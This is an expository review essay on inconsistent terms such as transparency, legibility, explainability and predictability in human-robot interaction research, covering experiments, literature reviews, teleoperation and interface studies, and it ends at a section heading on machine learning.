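# Transparency, legibility and explainability in robots and other embodied agents: inconsistent terms and their consequences for evaluation

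## What might a person want to know about a robot, and how can the robot show it?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, move and communicate together. One of its aims is to build robots that people can understand, so that someone nearby can tell what the robot is doing, what it will do next and sometimes why. This work also covers virtual characters with a body on a screen, so researchers use the term *embodied agents* for robots or characters that act in an environment while someone, the *observer*, watches.

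The subject has become more pressing as robots move into homes. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, note that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have been used in homes, and that companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing robots meant to operate among people. In one of their everyday examples of what goes wrong, an assistive arm brings a cup, but its movement doesn't show whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. In another, a mobile robot gives no sign of whether it will yield. Both robots may be doing their task correctly, but the person still learns what they will do too late to respond.

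### Two bottles

Suppose a robot arm begins to move towards two bottles standing close together on a table, and a person sitting opposite wants to pick up whichever one it leaves. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, ran experiments on a similar scene. They deliberately put the two objects near each other so that a reach for one would look very like a reach for the other.

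The person might want to know several things about the arm:

- Its goal: which bottle will the hand close on?
- Its path: how will the arm get there, and will it sweep through the space where the person's own hand is?
- The reason: why that bottle and not its neighbour?
- Its capabilities: can it lift a full bottle, and will it stop if a hand gets in the way?
- Its inner workings: how do the camera and the software pick out a bottle at all?

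Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. Someone who knows the robot's goal can still be frightened by the path it takes, and an engineer who knows exactly how the vision software works may not know which bottle the arm is about to pick up. The list could also be longer. *Understandable robots* (Hellström and Bensch, 2018) includes a robot's knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and even emotions among the things a person may need to understand.

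In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions they would want such a robot to answer. The largest category, at 21.4%, concerned details of execution, such as what the robot did, which objects it used and where it put them. Questions about the robot's abilities made up 12.6%. Why-questions made up 9.8%, including this one: "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" Only 2.7% concerned technical details, such as how the robot sees.

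The participants also rated how much each question mattered, from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, ranked highest, with an estimated average of 4.01. Why-questions ranked second from the bottom, at 3.58, even though research on explainable AI has concentrated on them. The gap between the two averages is modest.

Only 16 of the questions asked what goal the robot was pursuing, but goals matter more than this count suggests. The participants had watched or read about a task, and the instructions asked them for questions that a robot should answer by explaining itself. A person across the table from a moving arm needs to know its goal within a second or so, and has no time to phrase a question.

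### The channels a body offers

A robot can communicate in more ways than a program without a body, which mostly has words and pictures. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) sorted the cues in earlier studies into speech, text, movement, imagery and a remaining group that includes lights. Their review also documents how loosely the field uses its terms.

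Gaze works as a signal because people follow eyes, including a robot's. In *Role of Gaze Cues in Interpersonal Motor Coordination* (Khoramshahi, Shukla and colleagues, 2016), people mirrored the hand movements of a robotic avatar, which in one version looked at the place where its hand would go next. But people use such cues selectively. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), participants sorted coloured cubes opposite iCub, a humanoid robot that looked towards one of two containers before each choice. The robot looked at the correct container on 80% of trials for one group and on 50%, the level of chance, for the other. Only the group with the reliable robot made fewer errors when the gaze was correct, and only when the colours were hard to tell apart.

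Lights are cheap and visible from a distance, but people have to know what the signals mean. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot convey five messages, either with a strip of LEDs alone or with a small humanoid that rode on the base and could gesture, turn its head and speak. To announce a turn, the LEDs ran a yellow sweep along the strip, modelled on a car's indicator, while the humanoid looked to the left, pointed and said "Turning left." Across an online survey and a museum experiment, 33% of participants recognised the turn from the lights and 77% from the humanoid. Because the humanoid combined looking, pointing and speaking, these figures don't show how much each contributed. The lights did much better with an error message, which 77% recognised from pulsing red, probably because red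 already means trouble on traffic signals and household appliances.

When a robot explains itself in speech, someone must decide how much it should say. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020), in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, built a mechanism that selects what robots in a team should say aloud about their actions and intentions. It follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of giving as much information as the listener requires and no more. A person can read text when they have time. Wachowiak and colleagues used written reports, one of which listed what a robot had done in each room while its owner was at work, ending with its return to the charging station. Some researchers have used images, showing people a map of a robot's planned route.

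The choice of channel affects what a person still needs to ask. Wachowiak and colleagues found that 36% of questions after a written report were about execution details, compared with 16% after a video. People who watched the robot at work had already seen many of those details, so they asked more about its abilities instead.

### A movement that does two jobs

Unlike the other channels, movement can do the task and inform the observer at the same time, since the arm has to move anyway to fetch the bottle. Wallkötter and colleagues distinguish task-oriented actions, such as picking up an object, from communicative ones, such as pointing at it, and note that an arm movement can be both.

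If the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle, the shortest path runs almost straight ahead, and most of it would serve nearly as well for the bottle on the left. An observer can't tell which bottle the robot is reaching for until near the end. If the hand swings out to the right at the start, the observer can rule out the left bottle early, because no efficient reach for it would begin that way. The detour adds a little time and distance. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off between two adjacent targets, where the straight line is efficient and predictable but ambiguous, while a curve that deviates early is less efficient and more legible.

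The better path depends on whether the person already knows the robot's goal. Ordinary motion planners look for short, efficient paths. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that a person who knows the goal would expect this kind of motion, and it suits them. A person who does not know the goal is better off with the exaggerated reach.

All this depends on an *observer model*, the robot's or the researcher's assumption about what the observer knows, expects and can infer. The curve is informative only to someone who expects the arm to move efficiently, so it reveals nothing to a person who thinks robot arms always swing wide.

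A text explanation is separate from the act of fetching, takes time to read, and may draw the person's eyes away from the hand they ought to be watching. Speech leaves the eyes free, but Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that someone on the phone may not hear a spoken explanation, and that a passer-by on the pavement usually has no chance to question the robot afterwards. Movement is poor at conveying reasons. The arm's path could not show, for example, that it left the other bottle alone because the contents had gone off. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend relying mainly on motion to show what a robot is about to do, and using lights, sounds or words to clear up whatever stays ambiguous.

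### The main words in ordinary use

A robot's *legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer its goal from its behaviour so far. Dragan and Srinivasa, who also turned this idea into a formula, observe that people make an effort to write legibly when somebody else must read the page. In a diary, they fall back on habit. A robot's behaviour is *predictable* when it matches what observers expect once they know the goal. Handwriting in a diary is predictable to the writer's friends, even though strangers may be unable to read it.

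*Explicable* means that something can be accounted for. In research on robot planning, it describes a plan close to the one the observer would have expected for a known goal, so it is very close in meaning to "predictable". *Explainable* means that somebody can give an explanation. For robots, it refers to the agent's ability to give information from which a person can infer how or why it behaves as it does. Zhu and colleagues use a car's turn signal to distinguish explainability from legibility. The signal shows that the car is about to turn right, but not why. *Transparent* means see-through and, by extension, easy to notice or understand. It is the loosest of these terms. Some researchers apply it to a display that shows the robot's state, and others to an overall quality that includes all those described above.

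This loose usage causes problems when people compare results. Suppose two studies report that transparency helped. One may have used the word as Chen and colleagues did, for the descriptive quality of an interface, and tested whether operators with a fuller display kept better track of the machine. The other may have followed Chao and colleagues, who call a learning robot transparent when it shows its human teacher what it has not yet learned. A reader who averages the two findings, or cites one in support of the other, is combining answers to different questions. The names of scores can mislead in the same way. Wallkötter and colleagues note that "accuracy" meant a robot's performance after a lesson in one study and people's own rating of how well they could predict the robot in another.

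### How experiments put a number on understanding

A *construct* is the quality that a study is meant to measure. Nobody can observe legibility directly, so researchers need an *operationalisation*, a concrete procedure that turns the construct into something they can vary or record. Dragan and Srinivasa showed viewers videos of a reach for one of two objects and told them to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. They measured legibility by the time viewers took and the goal they guessed. To measure predictability, they had viewers imagine and draw the path they expected, watch the video, and rate from 1 to 7 how well it matched.

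Small decisions in a legibility test, such as which answer counts as correct, can change the result. Schreiter and colleagues call a signal legible if people pick its intended meaning from a list. In one scene an obstacle blocked the robot, and the correct answer was "error". Red lights led 77% of participants to choose it, but only 54% did when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked aloud for someone to clear it. A person who heard that request and chose "tried to get attention" would be marked wrong despite having largely understood the robot.

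An *experimental condition* is one of the versions of a situation that a study compares. Each participant experiences only one condition in a *between-subjects* design and all of them in a *within-subjects* design, where researchers usually vary the order so that practice or boredom does not favour one condition. Within-subjects designs need fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison, but they fail when seeing one condition reveals the answer to the next. Dragan and Srinivasa measured legibility between subjects because the robot reached for the same object in every video, so a viewer who had seen one would have known the goal in the others. For the predictability ratings, they showed everyone both paths because they wanted people to compare them. Many studies mix the designs. For example, Perez-Osorio and colleagues varied the reliability of the robot's gaze between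 participants and the difficulty of the colours within participants.

Measures also divide into *self-report*, where people say how they judge the robot or their own understanding, and *performance*, where researchers record what people do, such as how fast they guess the goal and how many errors they make. The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a visibly faulty home robot made irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests. Participants rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied.

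A last piece of equipment is *effect size*. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, and with enough participants even a trivial difference can pass that test. Effect size expresses how large the difference is. A common measure is eta squared (η²), the share of the total variance in the scores that a factor accounts for:

η² = variation due to the factor ÷ total variation in the scores

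In the video experiment, the curved paths had an average legibility score of 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73. The difference was statistically significant, but the shape of the path accounted for only about 2% of the variance (η² = .02). Other factors, such as differences between viewers, accounted for the rest. In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa set seven limits on how far the path could stray from the expected one, and these limits accounted for about a fifth of the variance (η² = .2).

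Some papers report *partial* eta squared, which excludes the variance that the study's other factors explain. It can be larger than plain eta squared for the same data, so the two are not directly comparable, but it can still be used to compare effects within a single study. For the legibility score of Schreiter and colleagues, partial eta squared was .12 for the choice between lights and a humanoid, and .39 for the choice between an online video and a real robot in a museum. Participants identified an average of 65% of the messages online and 35% in the museum.

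## How inconsistent is the vocabulary?

Loose vocabulary can lead to two mistakes, which psychologists call the *jingle fallacy* (assuming that two things are the same because they share a name) and the *jangle fallacy* (assuming that two things are different because they have different names). Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations* that the growing number of terms for how people relate to AI may lead to both.

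Work on understandable robots contains many examples of each. The review by Wallkötter and colleagues (journal version 2021) documents the problem in the most detail.

### The papers and their titles

The reviewers started from papers they already knew, ranked those papers' keywords by frequency and grouped them by topic. They used these groups to build a query for Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The query matched papers from 2009 to 2019 that had at least one word from each of six groups in their title, abstract or keywords. One group covered human involvement ("human-robot"), and another covered autonomy ("learn", "plan", "navigate").

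The search produced 263 papers. Two of the reviewers judged each one independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which left 32. Of the excluded papers, 46% were on another subject, such as materials science or the remote control of robots. Others involved no autonomous agent, no agent with a body or no human present.

The reviewers sorted the remaining papers by the main term in the title, counting "explanation" as explainability and "expressive" as expressivity. Transparency led with twelve papers and explainability followed with nine, including two papers that used both words. Expressivity had three, while understandability, predictability and communicability had two each. Five titles contained none of these terms. (This adds up to 33 different papers, one more than the review's text reports.)

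Because the count uses word stems, it can group papers that have little in common. The two papers counted under predictability have titles about predicting human reaching movements and predicting what assistance to give. Both appear to be about machines predicting people rather than robots that people can predict.

### Six definitions side by side

An appendix to the review summarises how the papers define what they study. The six definitions below come from papers by Chao, Sciutti, Chakraborti, Chen, Kwon and Huang, each with colleagues. The last column shows what the person is meant to learn under each definition.

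| Paper | Term in title | Definition in brief | What the person should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao (2010) | Transparency | Revealing to a teacher what the robot knows and what is unclear to it | Which examples to show the robot next |
| Sciutti (2014) | Understandability | Conveying features of an object, such as its weight, through implicit cues | How heavy the object is |
| Chakraborti (2017) | Explainability | Bringing the person's model of the robot into line with the robot's own | Where their picture of the robot is wrong |
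| Chen (2017) | Transparency | How well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning | What the agent is doing, how well, and what it will do next |
| Kwon (2018) | Expressivity | Expressing what the robot is trying to do and why it is unable to | What the robot can't do, and why |
| Huang (2019) | Communicability | Giving information that lets people anticipate the robot in new situations | What the robot is trying to achieve overall |

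Chao and Chen use the same word for different aims, so readers may assume they mean the same thing (the jingle fallacy). With Chakraborti and Huang, readers may assume that different words mean different things (the jangle fallacy). One writes about explanation and the other about communication, but both want to correct the person's mental model of the robot, so a reader who searched for only one of those words could miss a closely related paper.

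Some rows in this appendix give the wrong reference, so it is safer to check a definition in the original paper before citing it. For example, the appendix credits one definition of robot explanations to a 2008 handbook chapter on the social functions of emotion. The intended source is probably a 2018 paper on medical robots whose first author has the same surname.

Wallkötter and colleagues think that researchers' motives strongly influence which definition they choose, and they identify four motives. Researchers who want people to teach robots want the robot to show what it has and hasn't learned, so that the teacher can pick more informative examples. Those concerned with trust want it to show when it is uncertain, incapable of something or has conflicting goals. For teamwork, people need to anticipate what the robot will do and share an understanding of the task with it. The fourth motive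 is ethical decision-making, where people need to know how the robot decides and what it can do so that they can make good decisions themselves.

Papers with the same motive can still use different terms, however. The review gives four papers as examples of the trust motive, and their titles fall under four terms: expressivity, transparency, understandability and explainability. A reader can learn more about what a study measured from its stated purpose than from its title.

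### Does one definition cover them all?

In the view of Wallkötter and colleagues, all the definitions share three features. Each definition concerns a capability of the agent or a module within it. The thing to be explained is the agent's internal workings, such as its intent or plan, and the audience is human. They used these features to define explainability as an embodied agent's ability to provide information about its inner workings using social cues, such that an observer "can infer how/why the embodied agent behaves the way it does".

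Several entries in the reviewers' appendix don't fit. In one, the way a robot lifts a box reveals the box's weight, which is not part of the robot's inner workings. In the entry for Khoramshahi and Billard (2019), the robot has to understand what the user intends and adapt its motion accordingly, but the user need not learn anything. The entry for Lamb and colleagues (2018) concerns models based on human decision-making and doesn't mention informing anybody. The reviewers also stretch the phrase "social cues" by applying it to the twelve papers that used written text, typically on a screen.

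The definition describes what most of the papers have in common, which helps a reader decide whether a new paper belongs to the subject, but it is much less help in choosing a measure. In the earlier example of the robot arm and the two bottles, a curved reach satisfies the definition if the viewer can infer which bottle the arm is going for. A spoken sentence also satisfies it if the viewer learns from it that the arm left the other bottle because its contents had gone off. A researcher would time the viewer's guess in the first case and ask for the reason in the second, and the same viewer could easily pass one test and fail the other.

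The same holds for the studies in the table. An experiment on Chao's kind of transparency should check whether teachers choose better examples, and one on Huang's communicability should check whether people can predict what the robot will do in a situation they have never seen.

### What the search let through

One of the six word groups in the Scopus query admitted only papers containing "transparen*", "interpretabl*" or "explainabl*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. "Legib*" was in a separate group, alongside stems such as "obser*" and "visualiz*". The query would therefore exclude a paper that described motion only as "legible", even though the paper matched that separate group.

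*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) is a good test case because much later work builds on its distinction between legible and predictable motion. Its abstract and author keywords match five of the six groups, with words such as "human-robot", "legible", "planning", "collaboration" and "robot", but contain none of the three required stems. The closest word is "interpretation", which doesn't match "interpretabl*".

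The paper is missing from the core list, although Wallkötter and colleagues knew it, because they discuss its mathematical model elsewhere in the review and call legibility and explainability similar notions. Most likely, the search didn't find it. But Scopus adds its own index terms, which could have supplied the missing word, and in that case the two raters must have removed the paper by hand.

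If the stems are applied literally, they do not even match the nouns they seem meant to find. "Explainability" has an "i" where "explainabl*" requires an "l", and "interpretability" is missed for the same reason.

All this makes the count of title terms a weaker guide to the whole field. Transparency and explainability were the most common terms, but papers were unlikely to enter the sample without using them or a closely related word. Even papers on expressive or communicative robots also had to use one of the three stems in the abstract or keywords. The count is still good evidence that authors working on related problems use many different words, but it provides little evidence of how common each word is. Legibility doesn't appear in it at all, although there is a substantial literature on the subject.

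The reviewers acknowledge that their keyword search may have missed papers. They expected to find papers on beeps and other wordless sounds but found none, and they suggest that this research may use yet another terminology.

Other reviews used different inclusion criteria. For *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) included "legibility" and "readability" among their search terms and cut 303 papers to 62. Their list includes a 2015 paper by Dragan and colleagues on how robot motion affects collaboration. But they kept only studies in which the agent explains itself through an explicit communicative act, which excluded explicable robots, those designed to need no explanation. The two reviews cover almost the same decade, yet only six papers appear in both lists.

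The 2021 review overlaps even less with *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, by Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024). They built their general query around "explainability" and "explainable autonomous robots", found 803 results and ended with 22 papers. Their search covered papers from 2015 onward. The 2021 review includes 30 papers from 2015 to 2019, but only one of them is among the 22.

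Vocabulary can't account for all of this, because the reviews also used different inclusion criteria and searched different databases. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, for example, included only papers that implement a method for generating explanations and scored at least 7 out of 10 on a quality checklist. Still, anyone who reads only one review will get a picture of the field that depends heavily on the words and criteria its authors chose.

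### Growing pains or separate disciplines?

Researchers disagree about why the terms are so unsettled. Wallkötter and colleagues think the most likely cause is rapid growth, with precise terminology still developing. They also point to the many cues a body offers, which give authors more kinds of behaviour to name. Anjomshoae and colleagues instead attribute the inconsistency to people coming to the subject from machine learning, robotics, multi-agent systems and cognitive science without shared definitions. They list six neighbouring terms, including legibility, explicability and transparency, but say that comparing them is beyond the scope of their article.

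Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, also find that terms differ between communities, with AI researchers tending to write "explainable" and machine-learning researchers preferring "interpretable". Some authors treat explainability, interpretability and transparency as synonyms, while others give them different meanings without saying so. Rosenfeld and Richardson propose formal definitions to remedy this.

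They start from a learning algorithm L, which uses a set of records R, each with features F, to predict a target T. The features might be a person's age, height and weight. An *interpretation* 𝕀 is a function that takes all of this and returns a representation of the algorithm's logic, such as a list of the features that counted most. The *explanation* 𝔼 is what the user comes to understand:

𝔼 = 𝕀(L(R × F, T))

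An interpretation is *explicit* if the intended user can readily understand it, and *faithful* if its logic resembles that of the algorithm. Transparency requires both. A *justification* argues that a decision was right and need not be faithful.

Rosenfeld and Richardson's terms distinguish cases that looser definitions group together. By their definitions, a robot that gives a plausible but invented reason for choosing the left-hand bottle has offered a justification but is not transparent, even if the listener is satisfied.

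The scheme has drawbacks for research on robots. It assumes an algorithm trained on labelled examples, but a robot arm can plan a reach without learning from labels. The equation also has no symbol for the user, even though Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to form different explanations from the same interpretation. This omission is serious for a moving robot because the observer's expectations can determine whether a gesture is informative.

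Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme also conflicts with the 2021 definition by Wallkötter and colleagues. Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic, whereas Wallkötter and colleagues define it as the agent's ability to provide information. A robot that gives a clear account to someone who isn't listening might therefore count as explainable under one definition but not the other.

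If the confusion came mainly from the field's youth, it should have eased by now.

### Has usage converged since?

The latest count of terms in robotics seems to be *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023). It searched two databases for "transparen*" and several near-synonyms, and narrowed 1,126 results to 71 papers. Only 36 of these used the word "transparency". Some used terms that were not in the query, including legibility, explicability, comprehensibility and awareness. Only 22 of the 71 defined the concept they were studying, either in their own words or by citing someone else.

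Later reviews report no agreement either. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the field had no standard concept of explanation. *Assessing Transparency of Robots, Exoskeletons, and Assistive Devices* (Moscatelli, Brambilla and Lanzani, 2025) raises the question of definitions again for devices that people wear or use as aids.

Recent papers disagree about which term includes which. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* made explainability the broad term and transparency one narrow way to achieve it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) instead treats explainability, interpretability and legibility as parts of transparency. According to *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025), explainability answers what, how and why, while transparency mostly answers what and how and leaves people to infer why.

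The confusion grows when authors use one unsettled term to define another. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) notes that some authors define transparency through predictability and others through legibility. It quotes one definition based on predictability: "Transparency is essentially the opposite of unpredictability". Predictability here means that users can anticipate the robot's next actions, and the curved reach for a bottle helps them do that. By the definition that Dragan and colleagues use, however, the curve is the less predictable path. Someone who combined the quoted definition of transparency with Dragan and colleagues' formula for predictability would score the curved reach as less transparent, even though it helps users anticipate what the robot will do.

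Legibility has been used more consistently, at least among researchers who work on motion and planning. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach* contrasts it with predictability much as the 2013 paper did, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses it to mean reducing ambiguity about possible goals. Having a formula to cite has probably helped. But Schreiter and colleagues apply the term to any message a robot communicates, and they present this as consistent with earlier studies.

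Terms are also inconsistent in the wider field of explainable AI. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that authors still disagree about whether interpretability and explainability differ, often because they rely on the intuitions of their own disciplines. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) surveys the existing definitions and proposes another unified set, seven years after Rosenfeld and Richardson called for one. It defines explainability as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand it, which is close to the definition Wallkötter and colleagues wrote for robots.

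So usage has not converged, and the persistence of the disagreement suggests that it comes more from differences between disciplines than from the field being young. Growth may well have made the vocabulary less consistent, since newcomers keep bringing the usage of the field they trained in.

### The case for separate words

A single vocabulary would also have drawbacks. Dragan and colleagues point out that researchers before 2013 often described legibility as an effect of predictable, unsurprising motion. Defining legibility and predictability separately let them ask whether a path could have one without the other, and their experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict. If everyone had kept using one word for both, a designer could have made an arm's movements more "understandable" in one sense and less so in the other without noticing the trade-off.

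*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* makes a similar point about planning, where the terms have "subtle yet relevant differences". A plan that matches what people expect may still leave them unsure of the goal, so it must be clear which of these problems a planner is meant to solve. Wallkötter and colleagues criticise the inconsistency but concede that authors' introducing their own terms "might allow for a very nuanced differentiation between works".

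That benefit depends on authors defining their terms. Wallkötter and colleagues often had to infer from an experiment's design which explanatory mechanism it tested, because the paper defined the mechanism only implicitly. In the 2023 survey, 49 of the 71 papers did not define the concept. A new word in such a paper may mark a real distinction or just a change of label, and readers have to check the procedure and the questions participants were asked to find out which.

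## Why does "transparency" mean different things to different fields and laws?

"Transparency" has two everyday meanings. Something can be transparent because people look through it without noticing it, like a clean window, or because people can see how it works, like a watch with a glass back. Engineers who build remote-controlled robots use the word in roughly the first sense, while most other researchers use it in roughly the second but disagree about which of a robot's workings to show and to whom.

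### Remote control: the machinery disappears

In *teleoperation*, a person moves a controller and a remote robot copies the movement. Some surgical robots work this way. Many systems also send forces back, so the operator feels resistance when the robot's tool touches something. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed-Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (Black and Salcudean, 2025) describes ideal transparency as the remote side following the operator's motion exactly while the operator feels as if they were touching the remote object directly.

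Engineers express this through mechanical *impedance*, the resisting force divided by the speed of movement. Suppose the remote tool pushes into soft tissue at 1 cm per second and the tissue pushes back with 2 newtons. In a perfectly transparent system, the operator's hand also moves at 1 cm per second and feels 2 newtons. If the hand feels 5 newtons, the other 3 come from the machinery, for example the friction and inertia of the remote robot.

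Following Lawrence's 1993 analysis, the handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) defines transparency in general terms as how close the impedance the operator feels, Zₕ, comes to the environment's impedance, Zₑ. The environment's impedance is Zₑ = Fₑ ÷ vᵣ, where Fₑ is the force between the robot and its environment and vᵣ is the robot's velocity. The impedance the operator feels is Zₕ = Fₕ ÷ vₕ, where Fₕ is the force at the operator's hand and vₕ is the hand's velocity.

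Everything between the hand and the environment (the controller, the communication link and the robot) affects the result through four terms:

Fₕ = H₁₁vᵣ − H₁₂Fₑ

vₕ = H₂₁vᵣ − H₂₂Fₑ

Substituting Zₑvᵣ for Fₑ and dividing the first line by the second gives

Zₕ = (H₁₁ − H₁₂Zₑ) ÷ (H₂₁ − H₂₂Zₑ)

If H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 0, H₁₂ = −1 and H₂₁ = 1, this reduces to Zₕ = Zₑ. The condition then holds for any environment, which matters because nobody knows in advance what the robot will touch.

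Real systems fall short of this, partly because making a system more transparent tends to make it less stable. In the simplest design, the controller and the robot track each other's position as if a spring and a damper joined them. This design is stable, but the operator feels the robot's inertia even when it is moving through empty air. A force sensor at the robot's tip lets the system send back only the contact forces, which gives the operator a clearer sense of the environment. But when the robot presses on something hard, a small movement of the hand can produce a large returning force, and the system may become unstable. Communication delays make the instability worse.

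An assessor can test this kind of transparency with sensors at both ends, without questioning the operator. The operator doesn't need to know how the robot works, and has no reason to think about it if the system works well.

### Human factors: the interface shows what the agent is up to

Someone who supervises an autonomous machine is in a different position, because the machine makes the decisions and the supervisor has to judge when to step in. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, therefore look for transparency in the display. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, is the most influential version of this idea. It defines transparency as a quality of the interface, as shown in the earlier table.

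Their model has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers its predictions, such as the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain these estimates are.

The levels follow Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Each step builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't require their levels to build on one another, since an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

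They also don't expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less. A good interface leads operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, so a test must include cases where the agent is wrong.

Mercado and colleagues ran such a test. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews it in detail. Participants directed unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended one of two plans. The least detailed display showed only the basic plan. A more detailed one added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a graphic with coloured wedges. The most detailed display also showed the agent's uncertainty, for instance about how fog would affect speed.

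Participants accepted correct recommendations 87% of the time when they saw the reasons, about 11 percentage points more than when they saw only the basic plan. Adding the uncertainty raised acceptance to 89%, but this further difference was not reliable.

The agent in that study planned for other vehicles. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) summarises an experiment with something closer to an embodied agent, a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the mule through a display, and each used four versions of the display. The first showed only level 1 information, the second added the mule's main motive (such as saving time), the third added its predictions and the fourth added uncertainty.

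With predictions on the display, people were better at anticipating what the mule would do. They also understood its reasoning better than with the version that added only the motive. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variance in comprehension. The levels of the display therefore do not correspond exactly to the levels of awareness, since information about the future helped people understand the present. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the versions.

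More information can also do harm. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency in people who guided a convoy with the help of an agent called RoboLeader. In one experiment, one group was told only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group was also told the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third was told both the reason and the age of the information. Adding the reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the age of the information, which was hard to interpret, removed the gain. People reported more trust in the two versions where they performed worse, so using trust to measure transparency would have led to choosing the wrong display.

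These studies need to be compared carefully, even though they share a definition and, in some cases, a model. Bhaskara sorted the displays in five studies into low, medium, high and very high transparency. The medium displays all added the agent's reasoning, but the high displays added uncertainty in Mercado's study, predicted outcomes in the study of the mule and the age of a report in Wright's. If high transparency helped in one study and hurt in another, the difference may only reflect what each display added.

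The definition also changes as people cite it. Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface, but Bhaskara cites them for the statement that it "refers to an operator's awareness" of the agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. This difference affects what an experiment can find. With the interface definition, researchers can vary the display and test whether awareness improves. But if transparency is the operator's awareness, "transparency improves awareness" is true by definition, and a display that nobody understands is not transparent.

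Some authors also use the term for information about the human. Lyons (2013), whose model Bhaskara also describes, distinguishes robot-to-human transparency, in which a robot conveys its purpose, task, analysis and view of the surroundings, from *robot-of-human* transparency, in which it conveys what it has inferred about the person. For example, a robot might detect that its operator is tired and suggest taking over more of the work. A researcher could test robot-of-human transparency by asking operators what the robot has inferred about them. The robotic mule's display provided some of this information by showing what the mule had inferred its human teammates were doing.

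### Inspecting the robot, or asking it

A display for a trained operator selects the information the operator needs for a decision. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, by contrast, describe transparency in related work as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision making. In *Improving robot transparency* (2017), they tested whether seeing that process helps people who know nothing about the robot.

Their display showed in real time a simplified picture of what the robot's software was doing. People watched a video of the robot in an online experiment and the robot itself in a second study. The researchers compared the *mental models* of observers with and without the display, meaning their ideas of what the robot could do, what it intended and what it was for. Observers who had the display understood the robot substantially better in both studies. In one condition, better understanding went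 together with a stronger impression that the robot was thinking, so seeing what a robot's software is doing does not necessarily make it seem more machine-like.

Some robots cannot have a screen beside them. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers instead had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud as it made them. In initial experiments, this improved understanding about as much as the display had. But observers' mental models were no more than 59% accurate in any of the experiments in this line of research, so people can still be wrong about much of what a robot is doing even when it exposes its decision making.

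Wortham and colleagues appear in the literature with two definitions of transparency. One, according to *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, is how well users understand what the robot can do, what it is trying to do and how its situation limits it. An assessor who treats transparency as a mechanism could check whether the display shows the decisions the software actually makes. An assessor who treats it as understanding would have to question users, and a robot could pass the first check even if most of its users failed the second.

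*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* quotes Kim and Hinds's definition of transparency as "the robot offering explanations of its actions". By this standard, the robot arm from the earlier example is transparent if it says why it left one bottle alone, even if nobody can inspect its software and the listener doesn't follow the explanation. Bhaskara, however, cites Kim and Hinds for the view that transparency is about *understanding* why an agent behaved as it did. An evaluator could test the quoted definition by counting the explanations a robot offers, but would have to quiz the people who heard them to test Bhaskara's paraphrase.

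If transparency is defined as the opposite of unpredictability, a robot can be transparent without a display or an explanation. A researcher can test this by stopping the robot partway through a task and asking an observer what it will do next. A vacuum cleaner that takes the same route every morning would pass this test with anyone who had lived with it for a week, even if they didn't know why it started in the hall. Other researchers combine several of these ideas, and one questionnaire treats explainability, legibility and predictability as parts of transparency.

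### Machine learning: a property of the model

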